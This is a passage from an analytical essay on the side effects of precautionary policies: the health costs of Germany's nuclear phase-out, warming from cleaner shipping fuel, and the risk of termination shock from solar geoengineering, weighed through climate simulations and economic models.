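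|---|---|
| Generating and importing electricity | 1.19 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 1.82 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.13 |
| Nuclear accidents and waste | −0.17 |
| Total | about 3.0 |

On these figures, the harm from air pollution was about 11 times the expected saving from fewer accidents and less waste. That saving assumes that accidents and waste cost €3 for each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity. The researchers also tried €30, which raises the saving to about €1.7 billion. The phase-out still costs more than it saves, even with the lower estimate of deaths. In that case, though, the health damage alone is smaller than the saving, and the phase-out is a net loss only because of the extra cost of electricity.

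Jarvis also calculates how likely an accident would have to be to justify the phase-out. The policy would cost about €63 billion over 21 years, and high estimates of the cost of Fukushima are around €640 billion. The phase-out would therefore break even if, without it, the chance of one such accident in Germany over those years was about one in ten.

The actual chance was probably far lower. One estimate that Jarvis cites puts the chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima, anywhere in the world, at 50% every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. If they were about as safe as average, the hazard formula gives a chance of roughly 0.4% to 1% over 21 years. Even at 1%, the accident would have to cost over €6 trillion, ten times the Fukushima figure, for the policy to break even.

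That last step is weak if the concern is extreme outcomes, because the calculation allows for only one accident of one size. If accident costs have a fat tail, most of the expected loss could come from a much larger disaster, which would be hard to foresee from experience with a handful of accidents. The study is good evidence that the phase-out did more harm than an ordinary estimate of accident risk can justify, but weaker evidence about the worst accident that Germany might have avoided.

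The estimated number of deaths also depends greatly on how much additional wind and solar power the phase-out is assumed to have brought by 2020. The researchers tried none, 30 terawatt-hours a year, and 60. With 60, renewables replace almost all the lost nuclear power by the end of the period and the extra pollution is small, but the new capacity is expensive to build. The total cost is therefore about the same under all three assumptions.

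In their survey, Kunz and Weigt call the impacts of the same phase-out modest, but they looked mainly at the electricity market, where prices rose only a little and supplies held up. The thesis also finds that wholesale prices rose only about 3%. The largest harm came from air pollution around the coal plants, which a study of the electricity market would miss.

### Warming from cleaner air

In 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, and sulphur dioxide emissions from ships fell by about 80%. Sulphur dioxide forms tiny particles that damage people's health, but they also reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Shipping had therefore been cooling the planet by accident, and the new rule removed some of that cooling.

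Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt Reduction in Shipping Emission as an Inadvertent Geoengineering Termination Shock*, simulated the fall in particles and used satellite observations of the bright trails that ships leave in clouds to estimate how clouds would respond. They found that the rule added an average of 0.2 watts of heating per square metre over the ocean, give or take 0.11. Using a simple climate model, they estimated that this would cause about 0.16°C of warming, most of it within about seven years. The rate of warming in the 2020s would then be more than double the long-term rate.

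The temperature figure is probably too high because the calculation, for simplicity, leaves out the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which slows warming at the surface. The change in cloud droplets also came from a simulation, with no direct measurements to check it against.

Later estimates of the heating are similar or somewhat lower, but the resulting warming is often much smaller. *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?* puts the heating at 0.12 watts per square metre. In *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions*, Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) compared 18 runs of a full climate model with the rule to 18 runs without it. Average warming between 2020 and 2040 was 0.03°C, with a range from −0.09 to 0.19°C.

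That range includes both zero and Yuan's figure. The effect is too small to distinguish from natural variation, but the result doesn't rule it out. Watson-Parris and colleagues also show that a smaller experiment could easily mislead. Depending on which ten of their 18 pairs of runs they selected, the average could be 0.05°C of warming or 0.05°C of cooling. An earlier study using ten runs of the same climate model had found 0.2°C of warming by 2030.

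China's campaign against air pollution cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 20 million tonnes a year, compared with a cut of about nine million from shipping. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, ran eight climate models ten times each to study the effect of China's cut and found average warming of 0.07 ± 0.05°C. According to UC Riverside (2025), where one of the researchers works, the cleanup has added about 0.05°C per decade since 2010, which is most of the recent acceleration in global warming.

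One model gave 0.15°C of warming and another a slight cooling, mainly because they treat clouds differently. The simulations also placed the cut in the 2030s and 2040s, so the researchers used those years to represent what has already happened. Still, the average warming per tonne removed is nearly the same as in the shipping estimate, which suggests that the East Asian effect is easier to detect largely because the cut was bigger.

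None of this makes cleaner air a mistake. Clean Air Fund's *Cutting shipping emissions and global warming* calls cutting ships' sulphur hugely beneficial for health. The fund campaigns for clean air, but the harm from these particles is well established. Yuan and colleagues leave the trade-off between better air and additional warming as an open question for policymakers. The warming also matters for anyone who wants to brighten clouds deliberately. Mongabay's *Shipping emissions reduction sheds light on marine cloud geoengineering* (2024) reports that such a programme would have to run continuously to work and to avoid a dangerous rebound.

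Precautions can therefore create real risks, and in Germany the added harm very probably exceeded the expected harm that the precaution prevented. But all these studies estimate averages from many cold months, tonnes of coal or simulated years, and none measures the chance of a catastrophe. They give analysts good reason to look for side effects, but analysts can't use them to estimate how likely it is that stopping a geoengineering programme or pausing AI would backfire.

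### Double counting, invented harms and missing benefits

A list of risks can overstate the harm by counting the same loss twice. Germany's nuclear phase-out raised both the cost of producing electricity and its price. Part of what consumers lost went to power companies as profit, so adding the whole price rise to the production cost would overstate the loss to society. The phase-out also added about 23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to German emissions, which would do €1.1 billion of damage at €50 a tonne. Jarvis leaves this damage out of the total because the European Union caps emissions from power plants, so extra emissions in Germany should force cuts elsewhere. If the cap were too loose to force those cuts, the damage would belong on the list.

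In the AI case, "people die of cancer" and "the cure for cancer arrives late" can easily become two entries for the same deaths.

Other entries are exaggerated or wrong. Global temperatures in 2023 were over 0.2°C higher than scientists had predicted, and some people suspected the shipping rule. Clean Air Fund reports that research led by the climate scientist James Hansen supports the view that the rule contributed to the heat of 2023 and 2024. But Watson-Parris and colleagues find that its effect probably peaks around 2029 and was unlikely to be visible by the end of 2023. A careful list would include some additional warming this decade, of uncertain size, but would not attribute all of the record heat to the rule.

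Even when a harm is real, estimates of its size can shrink as researchers improve their methods. An earlier version of the German study, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), put the cost at $12 billion a year. A year later the central estimate was €3 billion, although the conclusion of the thesis chapter still repeats the old figure. Anyone proposing an entry should be able to describe each step from the measure to the harm, give some evidence for each one, and say how the harm compares with the baseline. The same standard should apply to the target risk.

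Analysts also leave risks out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) discusses the German nuclear phase-out in light of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At the time of the invasion, Germany was buying 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia. A list of health and accident risks drawn up in 2011 could easily have omitted reliance on a hostile supplier.

Side benefits are just as easy to miss. In the simulations in *Innovation Benefits from Nuclear Phase-out*, closing reactors encourages research into energy efficiency and low-carbon technologies, and the gains almost completely offset the economic cost. But a government could fund the same research and keep its reactors open, so the gains count in favor of a phase-out only if the government would not otherwise have funded the research.

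## Estimating the risk of a sudden stop to solar geoengineering

Termination shock is one of the risks that solar geoengineering adds. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know how much damage a sudden stop would do and how likely one is. Climate scientists have simulated the damage many times, but hardly anyone has studied the probability. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) object that commentators call termination shock one of the technology's greatest dangers based on the simulations alone. Most of those simulations model a worst case, in which a very large programme stops instantly and never restarts, and do not estimate how likely that is.

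### The conditions for a termination shock

Parker and Irvine consider stratospheric aerosol injection from high-flying jets. A termination shock would happen only if the programme was masking a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months or longer. Switching off a small programme at any time, phasing out a large one slowly, or restarting a large one soon after an interruption would therefore not cause a shock. People could stop geoengineering after starting it, contrary to a common claim, but ending a large programme safely would take a long time.

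How much warming solar geoengineering can safely mask depends on how fast the planet can warm without serious harm, and there is no agreed limit. The rate of warming peaks at about 0.2°C per decade in an optimistic emissions scenario and about 0.5°C per decade in a very pessimistic one. Parker and Irvine adopt an earlier suggestion that a sudden stop should add no more than 0.2°C per decade.

They then need to know how quickly temperature responds. In simulations where the carbon dioxide in the air suddenly quadruples, about a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. The slow-warming oceans delay the rest. If half the masked warming returns within a decade, the most that a programme can safely mask is

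0.2°C / 0.5 = 0.4°C

Under the same limit of 0.2°C per decade, safely phasing out solar geoengineering takes 50 years for each 1°C of cooling it provides. At 0.5°C per decade it would take only 20 years per degree, but that rate is probably dangerous.

Suppose a programme masking 1°C of warming stops overnight. About 0.5°C returns in the first decade, which is two and a half times the limit. Any further warming from greenhouse gases in that decade adds to this.

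Little of it would arrive in the first few months, because the particles take time to fall out of the stratosphere. The amount left after *t* years is about e^(−*t*) of what was there at the start. That means 92% remains after a month, about half after eight months and 37% after a year. Temperature lags further behind. Parker and Irvine cite a result that only 7% of the eventual warming arrives within a month of a sudden change, even with no particles left to soften it. Combining the two delays gives a rough timetable for a stop at 1°C: about 0.02°C of warming after three months, 0.05°C after six months and 0.12°C after a year. (This assumes that warming grows with the square root of time during the first year, which fits both the 7% and the quarter.)

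People would therefore have several months to restart the programme. With marine cloud brightening, which sprays sea salt into low clouds, the particles last only days, so people would have weeks instead.

### Simulated stops

The best-known comparison of climate models shows a faster rebound. In *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013) used 11 models to simulate carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, with the sun dimmed to cancel the warming. After 50 years, the dimming was preventing about 1.2°C of warming. The researchers then stopped the dimming and ran the models for another 20 years.

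In every model, the planet warmed rapidly after geoengineering stopped. The temperature gap between the geoengineered world and one that had never used geoengineering shrank with a time constant of 6.3 (±2) years, so about 80% of it closed within a decade. The planet warmed 4.1 times as fast in that decade as it did on average without geoengineering, which works out to a little over 1°C. The speedup ranged from 2.4 to 7 times across models. The models consistently projected that land and high latitudes would warm fastest and that Arctic sea ice would shrink quickly, but their projections of plant growth differed.

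Parker and Irvine's "half within a decade" is a share of the cooling that a programme would cause if it ran for centuries, whereas this 80% is a share of the cooling it has actually achieved, which is smaller because the oceans have not fully responded. A limit based on measured temperatures should use the 80% figure, which lowers the safe amount of masking from 0.4°C to about 0.25°C.

| Warming masked | Rebound in the first decade if half returns | Rebound if 80% returns | Phase-out at 0.2°C per decade |
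|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 0.05°C | 0.08°C | 5 years |
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 0.32°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 0.8°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | 1°C | 1.6°C | 100 years |

*Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) repeats a much larger estimate, made by Matthews and Caldeira in 2007, that the planet could warm at up to 20 times the present rate after a sudden stop. Such ratios depend on how much warming the hypothetical programme masks and on the rate used for comparison, so they are a poor guide to a programme of a different size. Jones and colleagues warn that their experiment is an idealized test of whether models agree, not a projection. The experiment also dims the sun directly, so the cooling vanishes at once instead of fading over months.

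For wildlife, the speed of warming matters as much as the amount. Ecologists use *climate velocity*, which *Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk* describes as the speed and direction an organism must move to stay at the same temperature. *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, a commentary by one of the scientists behind a set of such simulations, reports that after a sudden stop, species would have to move almost three times as fast as they would without geoengineering. Many would probably die out. On land, the simulated climate moved about 10 kilometres a year, while animals have recently shifted their ranges by an average of about 1.7 kilometres a year.

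The simulated programme offset only part of the warming from moderate emissions, so the result doesn't depend on an enormous amount of cooling, though it does assume a permanent stop. The commentary adds that the study does not show every scheme to be bad for biodiversity, since cooling could help some ecosystems that heat threatens. In *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*, a United Nations panel similarly regards an abrupt start or stop as a possible serious threat to biodiversity, with large uncertainties.

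More recently, Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, simulated milder failures (interruptions of one and two years and a ten-year phase-out) as well as a permanent stop. A one-year interruption reduced the cooling by about 20%, and the cooling then recovered quickly, according to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*. That is a bigger loss than the rough timetable above suggests, partly because particles take time to build up again after a restart. But if a large programme were masking 1°C of warming, a ten-year phase-out would remove the cooling at five times Parker and Irvine's limit.

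A programme might also fail only in part. *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast approximation of two full climate models that runs on a laptop. It can simulate several countries injecting particles at different latitudes without coordinating, any of which may drop out. If four countries each supplied 0.25°C of cooling and one stopped, the world would lose 0.25°C of cooling, which is about the safe limit even on the faster estimate. The regional effects could be worse than that average suggests. The emulator can estimate the effects of a country dropping out, but not how likely that is.

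### Attacks and backup systems

An interruption leads to a termination shock only if nobody restarts the programme during the buffer period. For each possible cause, the yearly chance of a shock is the chance that the cause halts the programme that year, multiplied by the chance that nobody restarts it in time. Nobody has good figures for either factor. Parker and Irvine instead trace the steps from each cause to a shock and look for places where people could intervene.

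They conclude that "relatively simple" policies would protect a programme against nearly everything short of a global calamity. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that this takes an absurdly rosy view of politics. (Pangloss is the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.)

A terrorist attack is among the most frequently mentioned causes of a sudden stop. Substantial cooling would need hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields, so attackers would have to hit many targets at once. A cyberattack might conceivably disable the whole system, but even then the operators would have months to repair it, and any capable country with spare aircraft could take over. Parker and Irvine recommend spreading the programme across many places, keeping backups, and guarding the equipment as governments guard nuclear plants.

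McKinnon replies that spreading a programme across several countries may make it more fragile. If the drones come from China, the nozzles from Russia, the sulphur compounds from Iran and the monitoring from Canada, an earthquake or an attack in any one of them could halt the whole programme.

Suppose four countries each have a 1% chance a year of losing their facilities, and that these losses are independent. If each country makes one essential part, the chance that the programme halts is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9% a year. If each can run the entire programme alone, it halts only when all four fail, which has a one in 100 million chance of happening in a given year. Parker and Irvine envisage each country having a complete system. McKinnon is right that efficiency would push governments and their contractors towards dividing the parts among countries.

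A complete backup creates a different problem, because its owner can take control of the global temperature if the main programme fails. McKinnon expects states and companies to race to build such backups, and sees a strong incentive to sabotage the main programme and then whichever rival restarts it first. Guarding against sabotage would be harder than guarding a nuclear plant, because aircraft move and the supply chains run through many private firms. Outside inspectors would have to check the defences, so the same rivals would have to trust each other.

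This argument is more about how often the programme halts than about whether anyone restarts it. A saboteur who wants to control the temperature has a strong reason to restart quickly, since a termination shock would hurt the saboteur too. Suppose backups cut the chance that nobody restarts after a halt from 50% to 10%. They would then raise the overall risk only if rivalry made halts more than five times as frequent. The danger is greater if rivals destroy one another's backups, because then nobody may be able to restart. McKinnon claims only that nobody is entitled to assume these things won't happen.

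### Disasters and the cost of upkeep

A war, an economic collapse or a pandemic could also leave a country unable to continue solar geoengineering. Parker and Irvine ask how bad the disaster would have to be before upkeep became expensive relative to economic output. They assume a cost of $50 billion in the first year, more than the highest estimate at the time. That would reach 1% of the combined output of the 20 largest economies only if their output fell from nearly $62 trillion to $5 trillion, a drop of about 92%. China or the United States could lose 70% of its output and still pay for the programme alone with less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza together reduced it by 13%.

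McKinnon calls the inference a non sequitur. States have failed to take many measures against climate change that they could easily afford, so their ability to pay for a restart is poor evidence that they would do it. Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp, in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), make the same point with vaccines. They cite an estimate that three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost $18 billion to $120 billion and brought benefits of $17.4 trillion. Even at the higher cost, each dollar would have returned $145, yet governments still left the world short of vaccine.

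Parker and Irvine have evidence for their view. Countries keep spare power stations, hospitals keep backup generators, and Europe, China and Russia each built their own satellite navigation system even though they could use the American one. But Parker and Irvine also mention the flood defences in New Orleans and the tsunami protection at the Fukushima plant, both of which were inadequate against foreseeable dangers.

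The record on emissions is weaker evidence than McKinnon suggests. Cutting emissions requires almost every large country to act for decades, at considerable cost, for benefits that mostly come later, while restarting geoengineering requires only one capable country to act within months to avoid damage it would soon suffer itself. The vaccine example is closer because the benefits were quick and enormous, but each rich country could protect its own people first, and geoengineering can't cool only one country.

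The more serious weakness of the 90% figure is that it measures only lost income. A restart takes working aircraft, fuel, trained crews and people who can measure the results, and a country might lose these long before it loses 90% of its income. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that fewer countries will be able to take over if the programme costs much more than expected or proves technically difficult. They also accept that a large enough catastrophe would force a stop and make backups useless.

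### Stopping by political choice

People might also stop the programme deliberately, for example because a new government opposes it or countries blame it for a drought. Stopping in the first year or two would cause no shock because the programme would still be small. According to Parker and Irvine, for opponents to cause a shock later, they would need to gain power, prefer a sudden stop to a slow phase-out or a different kind of particle, and impose their choice on every country able to continue the programme. They compare this with nuclear power, where people who opposed building a plant rarely want to shut it down by causing a meltdown.

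Parker and Irvine conclude that no single country can end the programme if several can run it. This also makes the programme harder to stop for the people it harms. A poor region that lost its rains might have no way to make the powerful countries stop, and the threat of termination shock would give those countries a good reason to refuse. Parker and Irvine think that side effects worse than a termination shock would probably be discovered while the programme was still small, so they recommend expanding it slowly.

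Their conclusion also assumes that nobody outside the program can cancel the cooling. Researchers have suggested ways to do so, such as releasing short-lived greenhouse gases or a substance that makes the particles clump and fall faster. These methods would be hard to carry out, but a country that succeeded could impose a stop on everyone else.

McKinnon's deeper objection is about how to reason when nobody can predict politics decades ahead. Parker and Irvine say that people can't draw useful policy conclusions from worst cases alone. McKinnon agrees that likelihood matters but thinks worst cases are the right place to start, and borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue. A danger calls for precaution if the possible losses are massive and their likelihood passes some minimum, even if nobody can say by how much. The likelihood passes if people understand how the harm would come about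 and the conditions for it are building up. Shue adds that the precaution must not cost too much. McKinnon argues that rivalry over backups is an understood way for a sudden stop to come about, but leaves open whether the conditions for it are building up.

Extreme warming passes Shue's test at least as easily as a sudden stop does. The losses could be massive, scientists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat, and the gases are accumulating. McKinnon would prevent that warming by cutting emissions. If the cuts fail, Shue's test, like the catastrophic harm principle, supports precautions against both extreme warming and a sudden stop. It can't rank the two dangers, because differences in probability above the minimum don't count.

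### When another catastrophe stops the programme

The events most likely to stop a well-protected programme for good would also leave survivors least able to cope with rapid warming. Seth Baum and two colleagues described this as a "double catastrophe" in 2013. In their scenario, a war or pandemic brings down the societies that run the programme, and the termination shock then hits people already struggling to survive. In Parker and Irvine's summary, that shock could conceivably turn a disaster into human extinction.

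Tang and Kemp call this *latent risk*, meaning a risk that is dormant under some conditions and active under others. A programme that masks a lot of warming may work well for decades and still leave the world exposed to any global shock that grounds its aircraft. They think this is the main way stratospheric aerosol injection would add to catastrophic risk. In their view, it makes the likely outcomes of climate change less severe but the unlikely ones much worse.

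Nuclear war is the starkest example. Smoke from burning cities would cool the planet while the geoengineering particles were still in the stratosphere, so survivors would first face deeper cold. Over the following years, the smoke and particles would clear and the masked warming would return. By delaying the warming, the smoke might give survivors more time to restart geoengineering. But the war could destroy the necessary aircraft and electronics, and survivors would be busy finding food and might struggle to cooperate with countries that had just attacked them. Nobody had modelled the cooling and later warming together when Tang and Kemp wrote.

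A solar storm could have a similar effect without a war. A storm the size of the 1859 Carrington Event would probably cause widespread electrical failures for months and possibly years today. It could also disable satellites and navigation systems and ground aircraft, with less than a day's warning. The damage would extend across many countries, so spreading the programme out would offer little protection.

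Tang and Kemp collect a few estimates of how likely global shocks are. For a large solar storm, the chance over roughly a decade ranges from 0.46% in one study to 20.3% in another. If these rates stayed constant, the chance over 50 years would be between 2% and 68%. One model puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year, or about 36% over 50 years. These figures are very uncertain, because the solar storm estimates vary widely and the nuclear war estimate rests on a single model. Not every such shock would end a geoengineering programme. But the estimates are high enough that an analyst can't dismiss the possibility of a global shock during a programme that lasts for decades.

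Parker and Irvine respond that geoengineering is not unusual in this respect, because people also depend on farming and health care, and losing those would make any disaster worse too. That is true, but people already depend on those systems, and the decision about geoengineering is whether to add another whose failure could make a catastrophe worse.

### Why an average probability is too low

Economic models often reduce the risk of termination to one number. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a model of how geoengineering would affect asset prices, assumes a constant hazard rate for termination, whatever the size of the programme or the state of the climate. This leaves out the correlation between termination and other disasters, and can make the risk look much smaller than it is. The model also assumes that nobody ever restarts the programme, which is pessimistic given the buffer period.

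Some invented figures illustrate the size of the difference. The last row compares the harm that termination would add in an otherwise healthy world with the harm it would add after a catastrophe.

| | Local trouble | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance a year of halting the programme | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance that nobody restarts in time | 2% | 60% |
| Chance a year of termination | 0.02% | 0.12% |
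| Harm added by the termination | 1 | 5 |

Local trouble halts the programme five times as often as a global catastrophe does, but six in seven terminations follow a global catastrophe. The total chance of termination is 0.14% a year. If termination in a healthy world does 1 unit of harm, applying that figure to every termination gives an expected harm of 0.0014 units a year. But termination after a catastrophe does 5 units of harm, so counting the two cases separately gives (0.0002 × 1) + (0.0012 × 5) = 0.0062 units a year, more than four times as much.

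Treating the two disasters as independent is a worse mistake. The chance of both in the same year would then be 0.2% × 0.14%, or about one in 360,000. The figures in the table give 0.12%, or about one in 830, so assuming independence understates the chance of a double catastrophe by a factor of about 430.

Backups also help much less when their failures are correlated. In the earlier example, four countries that could each run the whole programme would fail together once in 100 million years. If there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that disables all four, they would fail together about once in 1,000 years, and a fifth or sixth backup would make almost no difference.

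The last row of the table should count only the added harm, which is easy to exaggerate. Without geoengineering, the survivors of a nuclear war would face the same greenhouse gases on a planet that had already warmed. They would avoid the sudden jump in temperature, but warming might have weakened their societies before the war. Nobody has measured how much worse the jump would be, so the 5 could be 2 or 50.

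Phasing out solar geoengineering slowly limits the rate of warming, but Tang and Kemp object to relying on this because it prolongs the risk of a termination shock. A programme that masks 1°C of warming needs 50 years to end safely, and for the first 30 of them it still masks more than 0.4°C. Another catastrophe could cause a termination shock at any point in those 30 years.

Masking less warming limits the damage from a sudden stop, whatever its cause, and requires no action after the stop. Tang and Kemp think that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, and that latent risk matters only for the largest programmes and the worst disasters. They doubt that politicians would keep a programme small for decades, particularly if they had turned to it in an emergency. A small programme also gives much less protection. In a world heading for 4°C of warming, a programme that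 masked no more than 0.4°C would still leave people with at least 3.6°C.

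## Comparing a warming world with and without solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would prevent some of the damage from warming, so the chance of a termination shock can't alone determine whether it is worth its risks. *Risk–risk analysis* compares whole futures, with and without the programme. In *Would solar radiation modification increase or decrease overall risk?*, Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues compare a future without stratospheric aerosol injection with one that uses it alongside emissions cuts, carbon removal and adaptation. For the second future, they count the remaining climate damage, physical side effects such as ozone loss and acid rain, and social ones such as conflict and weaker efforts to cut emissions. They also count side benefits, such as more diffuse sunlight for some crops, but expect these to be small.

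They conclude that more cooling may reduce many climate risks but would probably increase the countervailing ones, and that nobody knows these relationships well. Anyone estimating the total risk therefore has to make assumptions about them. Two economic models published in 2026 rely on such assumptions and give very different results.

### Ecological debt

*The Geoengineering Put*, by the economists Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue, presents the more favourable model. A put option is a contract that limits an investor's loss if a price falls, and geoengineering limits the damage from warming in the same way. But the world also builds up *ecological debt*, the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature that greenhouse gases would cause without geoengineering.

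In the main version of the model, a country suffering dangerous heat starts cooling the planet when warming reaches 2°C, or persuades others to do it first. This happens when carbon dioxide reaches 512 parts per million (ppm), compared with about 427 today. The programme then holds warming at 2°C, so any further warming becomes debt. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the programme ends, which gives about a 22% chance over 50 years and 39% over 100. Nobody ever restarts it. The masked warming returns at once, and the world also permanently loses part of its productivity. If *E* is the ecological debt in degrees, the share lost is

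1 − e^(−0.0498 × *E*^2.5)

Hartzmark and Shue chose this curve so that the loss would be 12.5% at 800 ppm. They consider that pessimistic but say the true size is highly uncertain. They also try a flatter curve, with an exponent of 1.5, which gives the same loss at 800 ppm but larger losses at lower concentrations.

| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Warming without geoengineering | Ecological debt | Productivity loss, main curve | Productivity loss, flatter curve |
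|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.0°C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 2.5°C | 0.5°C | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 700 | 3.0°C | 1.0°C | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| 800 | 3.5°C | 1.5°C | 12.5% | 12.5% |

People are better off with geoengineering in the main version. Measured from today, the gain is worth 0.015% of consumption, or roughly $15 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy. The gain is small because deployment is decades away and cheap fusion power or carbon removal may arrive first. If neither has arrived when deployment begins, the gain from that point is 0.193% of consumption.

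A rough calculation with carbon dioxide held fixed shows where the gain comes from. At 700 ppm, keeping warming at 2°C saves about 3.4% of output every year. A termination would destroy 5.4% of productivity, which the model counts as about 6.7% because it assumes that people strongly dislike large losses. At the model's 2% discount rate, a permanent loss counts as 50 times the same loss in a single year. With a 0.5% yearly chance of termination, the expected loss per year is therefore a quarter of 6.7%, or 1.7%, which is half the saving. At 800 ppm, the saving is 5.4% and the expected loss is 5.5%.

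The full model gives a similar result. Above 831 ppm of carbon dioxide, a world that already depends on geoengineering is worse off than one with the same concentration and no geoengineering. Geoengineering also becomes the worse option if programmes last only 25 years on average (a 4% chance of ending each year) and losses follow the flatter curve. It then costs 0.006% of consumption measured from today and 0.073% measured from the start of deployment.

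Solar geoengineering comes out ahead in all the other variations that Hartzmark and Shue tabulate. Doubling the productivity loss at 800 ppm to 25% lowers the gain at deployment only from 0.193% to 0.163%. If fusion and cheap carbon removal never become available, the gain rises to 0.559%, because there is then more warming to mask. These variations are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single setting, but they all share the same structure.

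### What the model leaves out

Assuming a constant hazard has little effect on the estimated gain at deployment. When Hartzmark and Shue instead used a hazard that starts at 0.5% a year and rises by 0.5 percentage points for each degree masked, the gain fell only to 0.172%. But neither version includes a war or pandemic that both stops the programme and makes the resulting shock worse.

The model also omits side effects while the programme is running. It includes the possibility that people stop the programme because it disrupts the monsoon, but not the harm from that disruption before they stop. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge this omission, which makes one of their results hard to trust. They find that the best of the policies they compare is to start immediately and prevent all further warming, for a gain of about 0.15%. But more cooling will usually look better in a model where its only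 downside is the risk of stopping.

The loss from termination is capped too. Productivity can't fall by more than 100%, which is reasonable, but the model also assigns one fixed loss to each level of debt, which rules out an unexpectedly terrible outcome. This matters because risk aversion is so strong that halving productivity would count about 80 times as much as losing 12.5%. In the rough calculation for 700 ppm, if just one termination in 80 halved productivity, the yearly cost of the risk would rise from 1.7% to over 7%, and geoengineering would do more harm than good.

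The same reasoning applies to the world without geoengineering, where damages are also fixed and fairly mild, at about 5% of output for 3°C of warming. An extra yearly chance of one in 16,000 that unmasked warming halves productivity would cancel the effect of those rare terminations, and nobody can measure either probability.

The model also fixes the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.3°C, so it leaves out the fat tail of climate sensitivity. This matters because extreme warming is the strongest reason to want geoengineering and is also when a termination would do the most damage. If each doubling caused 3°C of warming instead, damage at 700 ppm without geoengineering would rise from about 5% of output a year to about 10%. But a programme that held warming at 2°C would have to mask almost twice as much warming, and the loss from a termination would rise from about 5% to about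 24%.

### A model with tipping points

*Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) uses a model centred on the risk of climate catastrophe. (SRM, or solar radiation modification, is another name for solar geoengineering.) The model assumes that this risk depends on how fast the planet warms. The chance of a catastrophe is about 2% at six times a "safe" rate of 0.015°C a year, 50% at eight times, and almost 100% at 11 times. Once the risk has risen, it stays high for the rest of the century. A catastrophe costs 25% of world output at 3°C of warming and more at higher temperatures.

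Their account also includes a social tipping point, when failing climate policy and mounting damage make governments desperate enough to accept a risky remedy. They would therefore start geoengineering when international cooperation is weakest, although running it safely requires strong cooperation. The model represents weak government through the yearly chance of failure, which ranges from zero to 10%, but doesn't simulate the breakdown itself.

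Estrada and colleagues first compare futures with very high emissions. Without geoengineering, total damage this century has a present value of $868 trillion. A programme that never fails cuts this to $393 trillion. If the programme fails in 2030, ten years after it starts, damage rises to $1,001 trillion. If it fails in 2050, damage reaches $3,698 trillion, even though the masked warming takes 15 years to return.

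Averaged over possible failure dates, geoengineering helps only if the programme's yearly chance of failure is below about 0.5%, or up to 4.5% if the warming takes 20 years to return. A yearly chance of about 3% is the worst, because a programme with a much lower chance will probably survive the century, while one with a much higher chance will probably fail before it masks much warming.

The two models disagree most about the damage from a termination. Suppose a programme masks 1°C when the planet would otherwise be 3°C warmer. Hartzmark and Shue's curve gives a productivity loss of about 5%. Estrada and colleagues expect the masked warming to return within five to eight years after an uncontrolled stop, which means the planet would warm at eight to 13 times the safe rate. Their formula then gives an expected loss of about 17% to 25% of output, roughly three to five times the loss from Hartzmark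 and Shue's curve.

Neither figure is based on evidence from a real termination. Estrada and colleagues call their calibration speculative and their damage formula a heuristic tool. The formula also favours the world without geoengineering, because in it slow warming hardly ever triggers a catastrophe. With very high emissions and no geoengineering, the planet warms at up to four times the safe rate, yet the formula gives a chance of catastrophe of only about 0.03%. Many people who want geoengineering as a last resort fear this kind of world.

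When Estrada and colleagues assume that slower warming can trigger catastrophes, a geoengineering programme that is guaranteed to end slowly looks better, because the world without it becomes more dangerous too. If the programme ends abruptly, the outcome is still usually worse than without geoengineering. In all the models, a long-lasting programme that masks little warming can be worthwhile, but a fragile one that masks a lot probably isn't.

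### Emissions cuts and carbon removal

The amount of warming that geoengineering has to mask depends mostly on emissions, which geoengineering itself might increase. Estrada and colleagues calculate how much cooling would keep temperatures on a moderate path until 2100, depending on when the world begins serious emissions cuts. If cuts begin in 2030, the programme has to mask 0.39°C by 2100. This rises to 1.05°C if cuts begin in 2040, 1.6°C if they begin in 2050, and 2.13°C if they never begin. Only the 2030 figure is within the 0.4°C that Parker and Irvine thought safe to mask.

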